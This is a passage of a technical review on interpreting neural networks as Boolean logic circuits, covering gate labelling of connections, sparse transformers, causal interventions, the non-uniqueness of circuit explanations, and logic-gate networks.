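| Names | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | The second "John" becomes "Alice" |
| Years | The war lasted from 1517 to 15 | Any number above 17 | "1517" becomes "1501" |
| Pronouns | Many girls insulted | themselves | "girls" becomes "girl" |

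Chen and colleagues checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same receiver and measuring how much the output changed. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, as we would expect if the first removal had already disabled the gate. Removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little, but this is weak evidence because the method selects OR connections for having little effect when removed alone.

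Combining the tests made the searches more complete. Removing the subnetwork found by the combined search damaged the model's performance more than removing one with the same number of connections found by corruption alone. Repeated searches also gave more consistent results. But the new subnetworks were not clearly better at reproducing the model's answers when run alone, since one input to each OR is enough for that. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

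The best evidence that the gate labels are meaningful comes from the names task, where earlier researchers had already worked out what many heads do. AND gates usually combined heads with different jobs. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to what followed it. The search found that it needs input from both a head that detects repeated words and a head that passes on the previous word. OR gates almost always combined heads with the same job, which is consistent with the heads backing each other up. ADDER gates often combined early and late layers, and they had the largest effect on the output.

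The proportions of the three gates depended strongly on the search method:

| Search method | Connections found |
|---|---|
| Greedy search | Nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER |
| Fast estimate | Far fewer OR than other types |
| Learned selection | Mostly ADDER, with few AND or OR |

All three rows used the same model and tasks, so these proportions can't be treated as facts about GPT-2 small. The sorting method also affects them. If one list is much longer than the other, some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group, so Chen and colleagues aim for lists of equal length. But if two lists of 100 connections share 60, each has 40 that the other lacks, which gives 40 AND and 40 OR connections whatever the model contains. The published proportions come from a combined search and needn't match this exactly, but similar numbers of AND and OR connections would be little evidence about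 the model.

### Gates or graded signals?

Chen and colleagues' gates describe how graded signals depend on each other. A gate-level description must also specify which activations stand for 0 and 1, and it must remain true when someone switches them. For these gates, "present" and "absent" mean only that an activation comes from the clean run or the corrupted run. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reuses the three gates and describes them as having states of 1 and 0, but this doesn't make the activations two-valued.

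The labels also depend on which prompt is the clean one. Swapping the prompts turns every corruption test into a restoration test, so every AND becomes an OR and every OR becomes an AND. In the pronoun task, a researcher interested in "herself" could reasonably start from the singular prompt and would get the opposite labels. Similarly, an AND gate on a chip becomes an OR gate if an engineer swaps the meanings of 0 and 1 on all its wires. Either choice of clean prompt is fine as long as researchers state which one they used.

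The scheme has no category for XOR. Suppose A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. A XOR B is then 0 in both runs, but 1 when only one input has changed. Both tests detect both inputs, so the method labels the gate an ADDER. Only changing both inputs together would reveal the mistake, because the effect would disappear instead of growing.

Even a plain sum can look like a gate, depending on how the researcher measures the output. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, and two heads each add 3 to the score of "Mary". The model uses a sigmoid to turn the difference between the two scores into a probability.

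| Heads still working | Lead of "Mary" in score | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

The heads' effects on the score add up exactly, but their effects on the probability look like an OR, because either head alone has nearly the full effect. The same problem occurs with KL divergence, which Chen and colleagues use to measure the difference between probability distributions. Corrupting one head gives a divergence of 0.04, while restoring one gives 0.86. Using lists of equal length corrects for this only if the problem affects all connections to a similar degree.

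*CLUE* (2025), a method for making language models forget selected information, converts ADDER gates into OR gates in the part of the model that should forget and into AND gates in the part that should keep working. This is a cautious choice, because it means cutting every contribution to the unwanted behaviour and protecting every contribution to the rest. But it shows that a sum can be treated as either gate, depending on the purpose.

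### Curve detectors

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) recovered a set of geometric rules from InceptionV1, a large Google network that recognises objects in photographs. Some of its units respond to curves of a particular orientation. The team worked out from the weights how these units are built from simpler ones that detect lines and edges, then used the same ideas to set the weights of another network by hand.

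A simplified example shows why such a rule isn't naturally Boolean. A curve is roughly a row of short edges, each turned a little further than the one before. Suppose a curve detector adds the outputs of three edge detectors tuned to angles of −30°, 0° and 30°. Each edge detector outputs 1 for a perfect match, and its output falls steadily to 0 as the error grows to 45°.

| Shape | Angles of the three edges | Total |
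|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | −30°, 0°, 30° | 3 |
| Slightly flatter curve | −20°, 0°, 20° | 2.56 |
| Straight line | 0°, 0°, 0° | 1.67 |
| Curve bending the other way | 30°, 0°, −30° | 1 |

Requiring a total of at least 2.5 would turn this into a yes-or-no rule, much like an AND of three edges. But the rule would no longer distinguish a good match from a fair one, and later layers may use that difference.

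To test their understanding, Cammarata and colleagues showed synthetic curves to both networks and compared the responses. The artificial units approximated the trained ones over a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the recovered rules are enough to produce the curve responses. But the test used only curves, so it can't show what else the trained units respond to in photographs.

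### Transformers with few connections

An ordinary language model has so many connections that even a simple behaviour involves a large subnetwork. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to avoid this by training transformers in which most weights are zero. They trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually zeroed more weights over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, leaving about a quarter nonzero wherever they applied the limit.

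They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it when every other node was fixed at its average activation. A node is a single unit or a single number that a layer reads or writes. When a sparse and a dense model predicted code about equally well, the sparse model's subnetworks were roughly 16 times smaller. Fixing only the nodes in a subnetwork severely damaged performance on its task.

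The subnetwork that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit in the first layer responds to both kinds of opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote. Near the end of the model, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening quote and copies the second unit's value to the current position, where it determines the closing quote. In Boolean terms, the first unit is an OR gate, and the rest of the subnetwork carries one bit, the quote type, from the opening quote to the current position.

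The main parts of this subnetwork have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the task uses only nine. The diagram therefore fully explains how the model does the task, but not everything these parts do. Only some of the nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data.

Another subnetwork determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head applies a soft threshold to that average. For example, the threshold might be 0.07, and the text might contain one opening bracket for a flat list or two for a nested one.

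| Text | Opening brackets | Length in tokens | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the subnetwork, and the model made them. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long nested lists, which suggests that they use a similar method. The long-list error is stronger evidence of averaging than a correct answer would be, because a circuit that counted brackets would not make it. A counting circuit could still make the stray-bracket error.

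The bracket subnetwork is more complicated than its diagram, which shows seven nodes and four connections. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They also left out 59 other units and attention channels, which have 1,217 connections. They studied three subnetworks closely, which they chose because they looked simple, and spent about one working day on each.

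They also tested whether the nodes behave like bits by replacing every node in a subnetwork with a step that could output only two values. They set each step's cut-off halfway between its two values, then adjusted the values through training. This often worked, but the results varied a lot between tasks. Some nodes needed more than two values. One in the bracket task had three, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. The values of other nodes grew steadily through the text so that the model would pay more attention to recent words. Allowing more nonzero weights made the nodes easier to replace with bits but also made the subnetworks larger, so sparse wiring and two-valued signals are separate goals.

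At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes a model worse at predicting code. A larger model can make up for this, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips work best on solid blocks of numbers and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

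They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small layers that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about colons and line breaks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, unlike those in dense models.

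### Logical rules for features

Other researchers leave the model as it is and write rules for its features. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for the attention heads of GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to describe each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. They then worked out from each head's weights which pairs of input features switch on an output feature.

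The simplest rules require one token to appear before another. For example, one feature activates when "If" appears somewhere before "then". Each rule is an AND, and a feature with several rules is an OR of ANDs. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, although the rules worked less well in later layers. The test compared each feature's strongest activations with cases where it was completely off, and left out weak and moderate activations, where a yes-or-no rule would be least accurate.

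Many features also have exceptions. The paper variously puts the share at over a quarter, over a third and a majority. One feature activates on "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" appears in the text. This looks like "A and B and not C", but in GPT-2 small the "not" is a matter of degree. (*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) builds graded versions of the simpler "A and B" and "A and not B" into attention heads.) Attention is a weighted average, so "twitter" draws attention away from "://". Suppose the two tokens get equal attention, with a value of 1 for "://" and −0.5 for "twitter". One "twitter" lowers the average from 1 to 0.25, and a second lowers it to 0. Friedman and colleagues saw a similar gradual decline when they inserted up to four copies of a distracting word. They also found features that respond to how often a word appears, which a threshold describes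 better than a short list of ANDs and ORs.

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for rules that describe a whole decision. They studied language models trained for tasks such as detecting spam or judging whether a review is positive. Their method translates a model's internal activations into words and records which words appear. In one example, "worse" and "amazing" were active inside the model, although the text contained neither. The method then fits either a Boolean rule with at most five conditions or a threshold unit (a weighted sum with a cut-off).

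Across six yes-or-no tasks, a weighted sum of 16 words agreed with the model 88.8% of the time on average, and a single word agreed 76.7% of the time. Always giving the model's more common answer would agree 50% to 57% of the time, depending on the task. When the researchers kept the same words but refitted the weights to the correct answers instead of the model's, agreement with the model hardly changed, at 88.7%. Most of the agreement may therefore come from both the rule and the model being right.

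The model's mistakes are a better test, because a rule can't match them just by being right. On 281 mistakes, the original rule gave the same wrong answer as the model 66.2% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the refitted rule and 50.9% for a rule based on words in the text. The internal words contain information about how the model decides, but the rule fails to reproduce about a third of the model's mistakes. Deleting parts of the text that were important to the rule moved the model's decision in the predicted direction more often than random deletions did, which is some evidence that the model relies on the same information as the rule.

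## Is there one right gate-level description?

Different Boolean formulas can correctly describe every output of the same network. For example, we can write XOR as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which means "at least one but not both", or as (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), which means "one without the other". The formulas have the same truth table but different intermediate steps, so it seems reasonable to ask which one a particular network uses.

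### Two formulas in one network

Sometimes only one gate-level description fits a network. The small XOR network from earlier has hidden units h = ReLU(a + b) and k = ReLU(a + b − 1) and outputs h − 2k. It fits the first formula, with h as the OR and k as the AND. It doesn't fit the second, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give h = 1 and k = 0. Nothing computed from these units can distinguish "a AND NOT b" from "b AND NOT a". A network with hidden units p = ReLU(a − b) and q = ReLU(b − a) and output p + q fits only the second formula.

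Now suppose one network has all four hidden units. Its output is h − 2k + p + q, and anything above one half counts as 1.

| a, b | h | k | p | q | Output | (h + p + q)/2 | (h − 2k + p − q)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The seventh column equals a OR b, and k equals a AND b. The output is twice their difference, as in the first formula. The last column equals a AND NOT b, and q equals b AND NOT a. The output is also twice their sum, as in the second formula. Both formulas describe the whole network exactly.

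Removing units doesn't settle which gate-level description is right. Of the 16 subsets of the four hidden units, six still compute XOR when the rest are removed. Two of these, h with k and p with q, are minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside them works, and they share no units. Removing k alone breaks the network, because the other three units then give 2 for the inputs 1, 1, but the network still computes XOR if h is removed as well. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that k was the only unit that mattered.

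### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. In one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, they found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly. These subnetworks had an average of 535.8 possible readings as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total.

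Hundreds of readings are possible because a graded unit has no built-in cut-off. The unit h can be read as an OR or an AND, or as a NOR or a NAND if low values stand for "on". The number of combinations multiplies across units, although many of them fail. In the two-unit network, for example, h can't be an AND, because then both gates would be 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), which need different outputs.

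Some of these differences are trivial. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 in any of six hidden units gives 2⁶ = 64 versions of the same circuit. But even if every subnetwork kept all six units and the count included all 64 versions, there would still be about eight readings for each subnetwork (535.8 / 64).

The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 minimal mappings that passed the causal test perfectly.

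The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. This network has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which to keep. With five units in each hidden layer, there would be 40 connections and about a trillion ways. Networks that had to learn more gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because a unit that serves several outputs has less freedom. A language model is much larger than these networks but also does far more tasks, so the two effects would oppose each other, and we can't tell from the small networks which is stronger. In an example with handwritten digits, the team found 3,209 valid subnetworks.

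### What a perfect score means

The causal test in this work is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activation that stands for one gate from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. Copying the gate's value in the circuit in the same way gives a predicted output. The researcher can then check whether the network's output matches this prediction, whereas a corruption test shows only whether the output changes.

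If we copy k in the two-unit network from a run with inputs 1, 1 into a run with inputs 1, 0, the network outputs 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0. This matches the circuit, where OR stays 1 and AND becomes 1, so the output should change from 1 to 0. Each gate has 16 ways to pair a source input with a receiving input, which makes 32 swaps for the two gates. The network's output matches the circuit's in all of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

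This is much better evidence than a matching truth table, because it shows that the network responds to these swaps as if it had those gates in those places. But another circuit may score just as well, and for the four-unit network two formulas score 100%. For the first, copying h, p and q together switches the OR, and copying k switches the AND. For the second, the gates are weighted sums of the units, so switching "a AND NOT b" on means lowering k by 1, while switching "b AND NOT a" on means raising q by 1 and lowering k by a half.

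A stricter rule, requiring every unit to stay within its normal range, could separate the two formulas. If the inputs are 0, 0, lowering k by 1 makes it −1, which a ReLU unit can never output. The rule would therefore reject this mapping for the second formula and keep the one for the first. But the first formula is not obviously the correct description, since p and q came from a network that used the second.

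The choice of replacement values can also reveal a wrong interpretation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked out 12 units in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero removed a steady signal that the model relied on, with no sign that it removed anything about a particular city. This cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. The 12 units also worked the same way on new questions. Those results alone made them look like part of the model's knowledge of capitals, but their activations were nearly constant across questions, and giving them their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing.

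Stricter criteria can therefore remove false explanations, but that alone would not leave a single explanation. The 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found already had perfect scores and no unnecessary units.

### When the mapping does the work

Researchers often let a gate correspond to a weighted sum of units, since features may be spread over many units. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the mapping from activations to gates can be any reversible function, however complicated. The mapping converts a layer's activations into the same number of new values, some of which stand for the algorithm's steps. The researcher swaps these step values between runs, then converts everything back into activations.

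They proved that with such mappings, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task perfectly. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as texts do.
- Every layer has a different pattern of activations for every input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
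- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a different activation pattern, a complicated enough conversion can identify the input and calculate all the gates itself. After a swap, it can set the activations to a pattern that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The network then contributes little more than a record of the input and a way to produce each output. The result doesn't apply to the two-unit XOR network because its activations are the same for inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no conversion can recover the second formula from them.

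The theorem shows only that a suitable conversion exists, so the team also tried to train some. One task was to compare two pairs of inputs and report whether the two comparisons gave the same result, which is an XNOR of two yes-or-no answers. When each new value was a weighted sum of activations, scores for the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network. With non-linear conversions, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. Whether the separate comparisons seemed to have largely disappeared by the third layer therefore depended on the choice of conversion. Non-linear conversions also reached more than 80% on an untrained network.

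The results for language models were more extreme. The team used the names task, in which a model must work out who receives something. Their algorithm for it had a single bit that records the order of the names. Non-linear conversions scored 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. An untrained model can't do the task, so its perfect score can't be evidence that it implements the algorithm.

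This has limits. A third algorithm for the comparison task, which stores the whole first input, scored about 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their conversions. The conversions for the names task also failed on names that weren't in their training data, as we would expect if they had memorised much of the answer. In the largest model, linear mappings scored higher as the model improved, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

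Any one of three checks would have exposed the false matches: testing on new names, running the same search on an untrained copy, or allowing only linear mappings. The restriction to linear mappings is the hardest to justify, because a network doesn't have to store information linearly. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests they too can learn part of the task. And the restriction doesn't guarantee a single answer, since both mappings for the four-unit network are linear.

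### Why the smallest subnetwork is hard to find

Another way to pick a single explanation is to take the smallest subnetwork that reproduces the network's output. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find one in a network made of ordinary layers of units. In a basic version of the problem, the task is to take a network, one input and a size limit, and find a subnetwork within the limit that on its own gives the same output as the full network for that input.

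This problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, which few theorists believe, no method can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Many related problems are at least as hard, including versions in which the subnetwork must be right for all inputs. The difficulty remains when the network is shallow, and also when an approximate answer is enough, at least under the standard definitions of approximation that were studied.

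Removing unit k alone breaks the four-unit network, but removing unit h as well makes it work again. A search therefore can't stop at the first failure and may have to try combinations of many units.

Adolfi and colleagues distinguish the smallest subnetwork overall from a minimal one, which contains no smaller subnetwork that works. They also define a weaker target, a quasi-minimal subnetwork, which works and contains at least one known unit whose removal breaks it, but may also contain units it doesn't need. Such a subnetwork is easy to find. The complete network works and an empty one doesn't, so if we remove units one at a time in a fixed order, there must be a step at which a working subnetwork stops working. A binary search finds such a step in about 20 tests for a network of a million units.

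The result depends on the order in which we remove units. If we try removing p, q, h and k in turn, the four-unit network still works without p and q but fails once h is also removed, so the search returns h and k. If we start with h and k, it returns p and q. An efficient search can thus return a valid subnetwork without showing that another exists.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier than the hardest examples. But they mean that researchers who follow the rule "choose the smallest" generally can't check whether a description is the smallest.

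### Are tiny networks a special case?

The XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues had far more capacity than the task needed, so the finding that they have many explanations might not apply to real models. Later work suggests that it applies at least partly to language models.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for subnetworks that do the names task, penalising each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the subnetworks were 100% accurate with every other connection set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 of the roughly 32,500 connections and shared 96, whereas two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. As the team went on to find 20 good subnetworks, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a good subnetwork with only three connections, and the search could still find another after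 removing any of the three.

However, removing either of the two subnetworks left the model with about 46% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Removing the first left 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections in place. So the second subnetwork can do the task alone, but the model fails without the first, either because the 96 shared connections matter or because the rest of the model interferes. The four-unit network does the same when it loses k. Showing that a subnetwork can do a task in isolation therefore doesn't show that it does the task in the running model. A search over so many connections may also partly build a solution instead of finding one, and running the search on an untrained model would show how much it does so.

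Yavuz tested every subset of one small group of units rather than searching for new solutions. The questions took two steps to answer. To reach "Scar", for example, a model first has to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 units and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only who the main character is. This made three small models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while 12 random units never had this effect.

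Twelve units have 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz measured them all. Often just a few units were enough. In the Lion King example, the smallest effective subset had four units in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For each model, these are the cases in which two subsets with no unit in common could each switch the preference:

| Model | Cases with separate subsets | Cases in which all 12 units worked |
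|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 | 8 |

Separate subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was unsure of its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs checking. It is plausible, though, because changing a doubtful answer takes a smaller push and therefore fewer units. The test also identifies only the units that can change an answer, which may not be the ones that compute it.

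Different subnetworks can still be samples of a single mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences of tokens, sometimes common and sometimes rare. For each model, they ran an automatic search three times on each of five token mixtures, which gave 75 subnetworks. The subnetworks had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but a subnetwork found with one kind of token usually worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by the subnetworks for most kinds of token recovered at least 99% of the performance. Interchange interventions between common and rare tokens also worked.

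To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. The tests correctly distinguished the two mechanisms. The team also found that the usual way of testing a subnetwork can overstate its accuracy, because it often keeps every outgoing connection of each chosen component, including ones excluded during the search. Keeping these extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

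These findings fit with those of Chen and colleagues better than they first appear to. (Niu worked on both papers.) Repeated ordinary searches tend to return to the same core, but a search that avoids the core can find another subnetwork that works. The core is therefore a stable result to report, even if it isn't the only possible explanation. But the alternatives aren't necessarily equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a functional test showing that its alternative subnetworks were not interchangeable.

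### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a network. This is a good answer for prediction, because either formula for XOR gives the right output for every input, and an engineer can use whichever is more convenient.

Controlling the network is more demanding. Suppose the engineer wants to stop the four-unit network from computing XOR, knows only the explanation that uses h and k, and removes those two units. The network still computes XOR with p and q. The explanation was correct, but the engineer also needed to know about the other one.

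An explanation can also be too broad to be useful. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared subnetworks for six tasks in five language models. When the parts were whole attention heads and blocks of units, the subnetworks were consistent and important to the models. But removing one task's subnetwork harmed that task about as much as removing another task's subnetwork did, because the subnetworks shared mostly the same general-purpose parts. Subnetworks made of individual units overlapped only when the tasks were closely related. Someone trying to remove a single ability would therefore do better with the finer description, even if both descriptions passed the usual tests.

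### Ranking descriptions by length

When several descriptions fit, the shortest is a natural choice, but how they rank by length depends on which gates are allowed. With AND, OR and NOT gates, the first formula for XOR takes four gates and the second takes five. A single threshold unit can also compute "x AND NOT y", and if that counts as one gate, both formulas take three.

A fair count also has to include the mapping. In the four-unit network, the mapping for the first formula uses h + p + q and k, a total of four terms, while the mapping for the second uses h − 2k + p − q and q, a total of five. This slightly favours the first formula. Including the mapping would also count heavily against the non-linear conversions of Sutter and colleagues, some of which were themselves eight-layer networks. But Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to decide how much extra complexity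 a better score justifies.

Description length has worked as a practical guide. Michaud and colleagues used it to choose between possible meanings for the states of their recurrent adder, and it led them to correct code. The evidence from chips is weaker, because length didn't clearly favour the true gate types in the circuit that Efe and colleagues disguised. Length might also narrow down the 159 mappings for XOR, since a minimal mapping isn't necessarily the smallest. In a large network, the hardness results mean that a researcher who finds a short description usually can't know whether a shorter one exists.

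## Are networks built from gates easier to read?

Researchers can build a network whose units are gates, or something close to gates, from the start instead of looking for gates in a finished network. Every unit then follows a known rule, so nobody has to choose cut-offs or search for a mapping. But a gate's rule describes only how it combines two signals, and a reader also needs to know what those signals stand for.

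### Training a network to choose its gates

In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2022) give each unit two inputs chosen at random from the previous layer. These connections never change, so training only selects which of the 16 two-input gates each unit uses.

Gradient descent needs values that can change gradually, so during training each signal can take any value from 0 to 1 and each gate becomes a formula. AND is ab, OR is a + b − ab, and XOR is a + b − 2ab. If a and b are the probabilities of two independent events, XOR gives the probability that exactly one of them happens, which is 0.74 when a is 0.9 and b is 0.2. When both inputs are 0 or 1, the formulas give the usual truth tables.

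Signals in a network often aren't independent. If both inputs are copies of one signal with the value 0.5, AND should return 0.5, but the formula gives 0.25. The discrepancy disappears once all signals are 0 or 1.

Each unit outputs a blend of all 16 gates, as in the gate-sampling model of Li and colleagues, which also learns its connections. The blend weights each gate by a probability that softmax calculates from the gates' scores. If XOR has a score of 4, OR has 3 and the other fourteen gates have 0, the probabilities are 61.6% for XOR, 22.6% for OR and 1.1% for each of the others.

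| Inputs | XOR | OR | Blend during training | Gate kept afterwards (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |

Suppose the network's error would be smaller if this unit's output for the inputs 1, 1 were lower. Raising a gate's score changes the blend at a rate equal to the gate's probability times the gate's output minus the blend. For OR this is 0.226 × (1 − 0.305) = 0.16, and for XOR it is 0.616 × (0 − 0.305) = −0.19. Gradient descent therefore lowers the score of OR and raises the score of XOR. After many such steps, most units give one gate most of the probability. The researchers then kept only the most probable gate in each unit, which changed accuracy on the MNIST digits by less than 0.1%.

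To classify an image, the network divides its output gates into equal groups, one for each class, and chooses the class whose group has the most ones.

| Images | Gate network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller networks | 97.69% with 48,000 gates | 97.92% with 118,282 parameters |
| MNIST, larger networks | 98.47% with 384,000 gates | 98.40% with 22.6 million parameters |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 62.14% with 5.12 million gates | 74.3% with 31.6 million parameters |

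The ordinary network for CIFAR-10 had finer colour information and extra training techniques, so the last comparison isn't entirely fair. The figures also date from 2022, and gate networks may have improved since. Petersen and colleagues were mainly interested in speed, and their smaller MNIST network could classify more than a million images per second on one processor core.

In one CIFAR-10 network with four layers of 12,000 gates, AND, OR and their negations were common in the first layer. Many gates in the middle layers only copied or inverted one input, and XOR and XNOR were the most common gates in the last layer.

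Each output gate in a network of this shape is easy to trace. Every gate has two inputs and there are four layers, so an output depends on at most 16 input bits and 15 gates, the same number of gates as in three full adders. But each of the ten classes has 1,200 output gates. Someone who had read the formulas for all of them would know that the network outputs "dog" when more of the dog formulas are true than of any other class's formulas, but might still not understand how those formulas relate to dogs.

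### Forcing threshold units to become gates

In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) let training find the wiring as well. Their networks consist of threshold units whose signals are −1 and +1. They train by searching for a solution that satisfies two sets of conditions, rather than by gradient descent. Each training example has its own copy of the network, including the weights.

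- Each unit must work correctly by itself. Its output must have the same sign as its weighted sum, and the sum must be at least a certain distance from zero, called the margin.
- The parts must agree with each other. Every unit must receive exactly what the earlier units sent, the final outputs must be correct, and all the copies must have the same weights. The squares of a unit's m weights must add up to m.

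Each set of conditions is easy to satisfy separately. The program repeatedly finds nearby values that satisfy each set and uses the difference between them to update its guess. Training ends when this difference, called the gap, reaches zero. The gap can grow for a while, which helps the search escape dead ends, but the search is not guaranteed to find a solution.

A large margin forces the units to be simple. For example, a unit might have five inputs, one of them fixed at −1 as a bias, and a margin of √(5/3), or about 1.29. Its squared weights must sum to 5.

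| Weights | Sum closest to zero | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.24 | Yes |
| 1.29, 1.29, 1.29, 0, 0 | 1.29 | Yes |
| 1.5, 1.5, 0.71, 0, 0 | 0.71 | No |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | No |

If an input matters, flipping it changes the sign of the sum for some setting of the other inputs. In that setting, the other inputs' contribution is smaller than this input's weight, so one of the two sums is no further from zero than that weight. The margin therefore can't be larger than the smallest weight among the inputs that matter. If n inputs matter, that weight is at most √(5/n), with equality only if all n weights are the same size. A margin of √(5/3) therefore limits n to 3.

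A unit also can't depend on exactly two inputs. If their weights differ in size, the larger one always decides the sign, and if they are the same size, they can cancel to zero. A unit must therefore depend on one input, which it copies or inverts, or on three whose weights are equal in size. With three inputs, it computes their majority, possibly after inverting some of them. If one of the three is the constant input, the majority becomes an AND or an OR. Only the sign of the sum matters, so the three weights can be rescaled to +1 or −1.

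This argument holds only if each unit receives every combination of its relevant inputs during training. If two inputs always matched, the unit could split one weight between them without changing any output. In networks trained to imitate random five-layer circuits, first-layer weights were close to those of simple gates, but weights in later layers varied more.

### Discovering a multiplier

Elser and Lal gave all 16 products of two 2-bit numbers to a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and four outputs. In the solution, eight of the 12 units were ANDs, one was an OR, and three only copied a signal. A separate search with a SAT solver proved that the smallest possible circuit has eight gates if the only gates allowed are AND and OR with optional NOTs on their inputs.

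If the two numbers have the bits a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, one of the smallest circuits is:

- bit worth 1: a₀ AND b₀
- bit worth 8: (a₁ AND b₁) AND (bit worth 1)
- bit worth 4: (a₁ AND b₁) AND NOT (bit worth 1)
- bit worth 2: ((a₁ AND b₀) OR (a₀ AND b₁)) AND NOT (bit worth 8)

In binary, 2 × 3 is 10 × 11. The product's bits worth 4 and 2 are 1, and those worth 8 and 1 are 0, which gives 6.

In long multiplication, the bit worth 2 is (a₁ AND b₀) XOR (a₀ AND b₁). The two ANDs are both 1 only when all four input bits are 1, which is also the only time the bit worth 8 is 1. The circuit can therefore reuse that bit to save a gate, but this makes long multiplication harder to recognise in the circuit. If XOR counted as a single gate, seven gates would be enough and the circuit would be clearer.

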